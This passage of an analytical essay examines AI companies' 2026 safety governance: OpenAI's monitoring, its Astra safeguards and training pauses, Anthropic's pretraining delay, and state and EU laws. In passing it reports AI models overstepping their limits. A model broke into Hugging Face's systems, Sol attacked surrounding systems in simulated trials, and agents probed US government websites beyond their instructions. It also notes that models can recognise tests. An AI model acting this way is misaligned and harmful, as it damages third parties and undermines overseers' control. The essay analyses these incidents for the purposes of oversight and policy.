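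OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run it. The figure applies only to monitored work and varies a great deal from one kind of work to another. Constantin describes it as a fifth of "the machine", which makes it sound like a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. Monitoring still takes considerable computing power on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol.

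Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wanted protection against attackers using the model and against the model taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI then built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the test that had led to the break-in. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra never did.

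The improvement is large, but the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI did not quantify that standard. About one trick in twelve got past Astra's refusals. OpenAI has further safeguards to catch these, including classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, but it did not estimate in its announcement how often an attack would get past all of them. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the company would have released a model that refused only 80 per cent. The perfect score in the simulation deserves some caution too, because models have become better at recognising tests.

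OpenAI's other main precaution was to restrict who could use the model for advanced cyber work. Access would go first to a small group of testers, and then to more people working on cyber defence through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI also accepted that Astra's safeguards might stop ordinary customers' harmless tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

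These measures controlled when and how Astra came out. OpenAI seems to have settled early whether to release it at all, since it was already saying in the first days of the pause that it would eventually do so. The framework is designed to allow this, as even a Critical model may go ahead with good enough safeguards. The sociotechnical critics complain about this limitation.

### A second halt in September

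OpenAI again stopped training its latest models in late September because of another set of incidents, less than four weeks after judging Astra ready. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that during the summer its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The agents did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

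OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. It did not name a threshold or test that outsiders could use to judge when it had reason to be confident. These incidents dated from the summer, so they don't show that the safeguards announced on 1 September had failed, but they do show that OpenAI was still finding out what its models had done during the months when it was deciding that they were under control.

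### The unfinished rewrite and the preparedness team

OpenAI announced in August that it would change the Preparedness Framework to cover training and release together and to suit more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, because models were nearing or reaching the framework's Critical levels.

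The new version does not seem to have appeared by mid-November. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, gives an overview of its safeguards from research to release, but OpenAI does not present it as the new framework. So OpenAI changed its practices before updating its rules. This was sensible in an emergency, but for at least three months outsiders could hold the company only to the old document, which OpenAI itself considered too narrow.

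The September document suggests that the rewrite could be an improvement. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though the company calls that an "aspirational north star". Staff would then have to argue that training was safe whether or not a test had found a dangerous ability, which is close to what the risk-management critics wanted. Such a rule might also have covered the model that escaped. But OpenAI is rewriting its strictest requirements just after a model first triggered them, and Anthropic loosened its own as its models approached the corresponding thresholds, so readers will need to compare the two versions line by line.

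The status of the team behind the framework is also in dispute. In August the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The work had gone to senior staff in existing teams, and the company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, gives both accounts and notes that the newspaper has not withdrawn its story.

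Both sides agree that separate leaders are now responsible for separate subjects, but they disagree about whether what remains is still a team. Constantin objected that no single team now has the whole picture, and OpenAI can answer that one executive does. The company still reached an unwelcome conclusion about Astra about a week after the reorganisation. That is reassuring, but cybersecurity fits under one leader, and a danger that spans several subjects would be a harder test of the arrangement.

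### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced in his essay on pacing AI development that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that Anthropic had put off "the pretraining of our next model" from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the delay as a pause in the release, although the same article explains that the company had pushed back training. The later start will probably delay the release too.

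The halt to general releases that Eadicicco reported appears to be a separate measure. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also lists paused launches among the voluntary steps Amodei described, but doesn't say which launches were paused or for how long.

Amodei explained that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. The delay was mainly to give staff time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said it was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. Rumours circulated that weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption with AI, but Amodei's explanation does not connect them to the delay. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours when Nolan reported on the delay,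 and some experts thought some of the claims were probably overblown or based on wrong information.

The announcement came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The passage about the delay mentions neither the Responsible Scaling Policy nor any threshold. Amodei instead presented the company's voluntary steps as showing its belief in the principles he wanted lawmakers to adopt, and hoped to formalise them over time. Going by the public explanation, executives made this decision on their own judgement.

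The delay still worked like an if-then commitment, but under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would have published the condition beforehand and promised to act on it. In November 2026 the executives chose both the condition and the consequence, and the public learned of them after the delay had begun.

Amodei said Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff in recent months, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

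Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day waiting period. When Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait that long before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is meant as a small first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve AI, and he has suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry as a whole. Two weeks would give staff some time to notice a problem before they built on the new model. But the rule as he described it doesn't specify what staff must find out before the wait ends.

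### What caused each delay

The table sorts the delays by the reasons the companies gave. "Judgement" means that executives cited neither a threshold nor an incident.

| What the company held back | Stated cause | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: advanced models running code or using the internet in its research systems | Incident | Restored case by case |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Incident | Two weeks |
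| OpenAI: Astra work without the stricter security | Threshold | From 7 August until each task met the requirements |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Incident and threshold | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: open access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Threshold | Restricted at launch, to widen later |
| OpenAI: training of its latest models in September | Incident | Until it was confident of having additional safeguards |
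| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Judgement | At least six weeks, from November |

Defenders of the policies can point to OpenAI's handling of Astra. OpenAI had set out its framework in 2023, long before any model came near the Critical level. When one did, the company slowed down on preliminary evidence and announced the slowdown the next day. If-then commitments were meant to work much like this. Without the framework, OpenAI might still have worried about Astra, but it would have had to decide quickly what to do and then persuade its staff to accept the delay.

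The rest of the table suggests, less flatteringly, that companies stop when something goes wrong or when their leaders decide to. A company whose product had just broken into another firm's computers would probably have halted some work even without a scaling policy. The policies were also supposed to give warning before any harm occurred, but at Hugging Face the harm came before any warning.

Anthropic's delay can support opposite conclusions about its policy. Karnofsky argued for version 3 partly on the ground that people who care about safety will do good work without an automatic penalty, and the delay fits that argument because no published rule clearly obliged the company to hold back the model. But the delay also weakens Anthropic's argument that it could not restrain itself alone. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, so if Anthropic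 had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. The company evidently thought it could accept that loss. The old promise was more demanding, because a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, however long that took.

But when a decision depends on the people in charge, different people, or the same people under more pressure, might not repeat it. Employees and rivals could not have predicted the delay from the policy, and they cannot count on another delay.

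### Whether the delays were costly

On a more cynical reading, Anthropic gave up very little. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, one commenter wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a blatant trick. A third considered the staff transfers a real sacrifice, but noted that OpenAI had been slowed by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic risked losing less ground than the six weeks suggest.

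The company also had reasons to want good publicity. It had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters that day, demanding a ban on AI that improves itself, and several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster, but one morning's trading shows little about how much it cost the company. The decision could also have been sincere even if it helped the company's reputation.

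The staff transfers are the strongest evidence against the cynical reading. Anthropic could present an ordinary gap in its schedule as a pause, but it would be unlikely to move more than 100 people, including leaders of the teams that build its models, just for publicity. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could help settle the question by comparing the delay with the training schedule from before the decision.

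### Technical repairs and the decision to resume

Both companies used their delays mainly for technical work. OpenAI isolated its research systems better, added monitoring and trained its models to respect restrictions. Anthropic is improving its security and its models' alignment. These measures suit the problems, since a model that escapes through weak isolation calls for stronger isolation. The charge of solutionism would be fair only if the companies ignored causes that technology could not fix. One such cause at OpenAI was that staff trusted their estimate of a model's abilities enough to leave it unmonitored. Monitoring every advanced model that uses tools makes that mistake less dangerous, and the rule that staff must stop when in doubt changes how people work. The staff transfers and the waiting period at Anthropic are also organisational measures.

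The charge of technocracy is harder to answer, because each company decided for itself when it had done enough. OpenAI wrote the new requirements for its training systems, judged that it had met them and restarted its largest run. It then decided Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It had promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test the model's capabilities, but its published framework gives none of them a veto over release.

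Anthropic faces the same decision in January, and has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. Amodei's explanation of the delay does not define the higher standard of alignment and security that the next model must meet. Unless the company publishes that standard before training begins, outsiders will have nothing to check its decision against.

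## Who sets the acceptable risk and who checks the company

When a company decides that a model is safe enough to train or release, the decision involves almost nobody who would suffer from a mistake. That would matter less if outsiders had helped set the acceptable level of risk, or if they could check the company's judgement and overrule it. Since 2023 outsiders have gained more ways to check the companies, but they have had very little say in setting that level.

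### Choosing the dangers and the level of risk

Anthropic and OpenAI consult experts about which dangers to cover. But their policies and Google DeepMind's describe no public consultation on the thresholds, and no role for elected bodies or the people a disaster would hit hardest.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both run or funded public consultation on how a model should treat its users. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the results. The same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. But neither company seems to have asked people how much extra risk of an engineered pandemic they would accept in return for faster medical research.

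Such an exercise would be hard to run well. Most people struggle to compare very small probabilities, and 1,000 Americans could not accept the risk of a pandemic on behalf of everyone else. But neither can company executives, who also profit from the release.

Legislatures have settled part of the question by defining catastrophe. California's SB 53 covers incidents in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths as its example, so the California definition includes much smaller incidents. The lawmakers did not set an acceptable probability for such incidents, which a risk threshold also needs.

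The European Union involved more people. Thirteen independent experts drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission says more than 1,000 participants contributed, including companies, academics and campaign groups. The code names four dangers that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses the same four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework a year earlier, so a public process seems to have put a danger back on a company's list. This is the best example so far of outsiders influencing what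 a company has to consider.

### Reviewers whom the company chooses

An outside reviewer is a fairly weak check if the company picks the reviewer and decides what to show them. Anthropic's Trust can now call for a review, but otherwise Anthropic must commission one only in narrow circumstances. GovAI objected that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. Anthropic defends its approach by citing a shortage of suitable reviewers. GovAI answers that a promise to work with independent organisations would help create more of them, since founders would know they had a customer.

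Who pays the evaluators is a further problem. Under the draft federal bill that Anthropic has been circulating, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would stop a company from buying a good report, but evaluators might still be lenient to keep its business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a strict agency could lose business whether or not its fee depended on the rating. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the evaluators itself and charging the companies a levy.

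### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators work inside a company with about the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Amodei writes that by the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

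The main advantage of embedded evaluators is that they attend meetings and look at the systems, so they can notice what is missing, whereas readers of a Risk Report see only what the company chose to write about. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have asked why nobody was monitoring the models that broke into Hugging Face.

The public benefits from this access only if the evaluators can publish what they find. Evaluators who need the company's permission for every sentence are closer to consultants. Someone must also be able to act on a bad finding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do not run the power plants where they are stationed, but they work for an agency that can shut one down. Amodei's proposals for legislation would similarly let the government block a model. Until such a law exists, Anthropic's evaluators have access because the company volunteered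 it, and no regulator with that power backs them.

However much they see, evaluators have no more authority than the company to decide for the public whether the remaining danger is worth accepting.

### What the laws require

The laws that now require scaling policies differ in what they demand and who enforces them.

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers of the most capable models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including how they use thresholds. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and they may not retaliate against employees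 covered by the law who report a serious danger or a violation.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the duty applies to.

An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030 of whether companies had substantially followed their own protocols, but the final law does not. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, other late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal models confidential. The public therefore cannot read the assessments of these models, which might do harm even before any customer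 sees them.

New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reports that the governor's version also reduced the maximum fines passed by the legislature, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

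The important difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers pay for it through fees, and it can issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's powers broad and notes that it has been a leader in regulating cybersecurity for almost a decade. An agency like this could eventually ask for more than a company has offered. But the law firm warns that both state laws could conflict with federal policy, because President Trump has directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

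The European code goes further than either state. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act behind the code is binding, so a company that doesn't sign has to show some other way of complying. Signatories must write down and justify criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. They must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

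The Act lets the Commission demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
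| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The company | The company, unless the office's rules change this | The company, which must justify it to the Commission |

None of the three sets a level of safety in advance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues had already observed in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025) that official frameworks for general-purpose AI focused largely on transparency and risk assessment.

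The best defence of this approach comes from Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53. AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws, and Ziosi and her colleagues don't think it should be final. Under the law, companies design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies can verify their claims.

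Verification requires public bodies with enough expertise of their own, and the pool of experts is small, as the report's list of contributors shows. Since working on the report, one of its thirteen writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives companies' reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but a state that wants to check the companies will be competing with them for the same people.

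### Alleged breaches and a lawsuit

In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said this was a misreading, but it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report, according to Fortune (2026).

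This is an awkward way to enforce a rule, because the company wrote the text and also interpreted it when releasing the model. In contract law, courts may read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. Without a similar principle, a company benefits from vague wording.

A second accusation, in September, was easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four categories. According to Forlini and Nolan, OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or Astra. It had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which, the Midas Project pointed out, does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It also said that the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

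If the accusation is right, OpenAI skipped the assessment most relevant to the accident it had disclosed in July. But it could have avoided the accusation by never promising tiers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that under the law, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Because the law penalizes companies for breaking their promises but requires few specific ones, it gives them a reason to promise less.

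California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further than the watchdogs. In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The next day, Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported that Bonta's office was also looking very closely at Anthropic. A coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

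California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

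Public nuisance law is much older than safety frameworks, and it does not depend on what a company promised. A court deciding the claim would have to consider whether OpenAI had exposed the public to an unreasonable danger. That is closer to judging the acceptable level of risk than anything in SB 53, but a court does it after the event and for one company at a time.

### When the government decides on a release

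The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a model without any of these mechanisms. An executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly created no licences. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

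Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and argues that they amount to a licensing system in practice.

For 19 days the state exercised a power that no reviewer or trustee had. It acted under an export control law, so it didn't matter whether Anthropic's policy was wrong or whether Anthropic had broken it, and the companies' thresholds and safety reports were irrelevant.

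An elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to make such a decision for the public, but people can challenge the decision only if they know the standard behind it. *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The government can reasonably keep weapons tests secret, but if it also hides who decides and by what rule, citizens are in roughly the same position as when companies decided alone, and the companies at least publish long reports.

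### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's bill

In his November essay, Amodei asks for a more orderly version of this power. Stanton (2026) sets out Amodei's five principles in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and they would disclose serious incidents.
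2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block both commercial releases and internal training if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period like the one Anthropic is trying.
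5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would change the most, because it takes the final decision away from the company and covers models that are never sold. Amodei also wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, and the value of that safeguard was clear after June. He wants compulsion because, even if most companies behave safely, one that doesn't could endanger everyone.

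He opposes two things companies often seek in exchange for regulation. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can build on, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both.

Anthropic's draft bill is narrower and would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. It would also override some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had been making since June.

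The word "imminent" in the bill could prevent the government from acting on unlikely disasters. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic to about 1 per cent, as in Righetti's estimate. A lawyer could argue that the epidemic is not imminent because it has a 99 per cent chance of not happening this year. Amodei's essay uses the phrase "unacceptable risk" instead, which would let the government act on probabilities. If Anthropic wants the standard in the essay, it will have to rewrite the bill.

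In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) objected more to the source of such proposals than to their content. He agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. His objection is a good reason to read the proposals sceptically, but not to reject them, because a law that let an agency block Anthropic's models would reduce Amodei's power no matter who proposed it.

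Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told *Newsweek* that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might be willing to cooperate.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), under the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart such systems become, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds.

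The second principle is an if-then commitment for the whole industry. It would answer the collective action argument if every company had to keep it.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward a week earlier as a common measure for industry-wide limits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, and each time it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

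perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of the probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which usually goes with greater general ability.

This is attractive as a public measure because it gives one number for every company, takes little computation, and does not require anyone to handle dangerous biology. An outside body could check it using a secret set of texts, but would have to decide how to compare models that divide text into tokens differently, since that changes the result.

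A larger difficulty is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can become more dangerous without improving at that. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make it much more capable at hacking or long tasks. OpenAI identified Astra as a critical danger by testing how well it could carry out cyberattacks. A limit on perplexity might slow the first stage of training for everyone, but regulators would still need tests of particular abilities, and the existing doubts about those tests would remain.

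A shared ceiling would be a real limit if someone enforced it, so Downes, who writes about learning technology, is too dismissive in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". But the two principles leave open who would set the first ceiling, who could raise it, and who would judge whether safeguards were sufficient. Deciding how much smarter than people a machine may become is hardly a technical matter, and a precise metric could make it look like one.

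OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, had already called for common measurements, incident reporting and a way of linking national and international standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a weakness in an earlier OpenAI blueprint that could also affect these plans. The blueprint presented its obligations as a list, but they had to be met in sequence, and OpenAI had not stated the prerequisites. For example, lawmakers cannot require companies to pass a common test until someone has built one.

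### Whether law makes the policies public

Writing scaling policies into law has given outsiders powers they did not have in 2023. An attorney general can penalise a company for ignoring its own framework, the law protects employees who report a danger, and companies must publicly explain why they changed their rules. In Europe, officials can question the reasoning behind a company's criteria and, as a last resort, remove a model from the market.

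The two state laws still mostly give a company's own expert judgement the force of law. They require the company to choose a level of safety and then hold it to that choice. Disclosure laws of this kind work well when readers can act on what they learn, as investors do when they sell shares in a company whose accounts they dislike. People who disagree with a company's assumptions about pandemics have no similar way to avoid the risk.

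The European code is partly public governance, since the company must defend its criteria to an authority that can overrule it. New York's law could also become partly public governance if the new office used its powers to require particular tests or a minimum level of protection. Amodei's second principle would go further than either state law if Congress, or an agency answerable to it, defined "unacceptable" through open hearings. If the companies' own advisers defined it, the government would be enforcing a decision that the public had not made.
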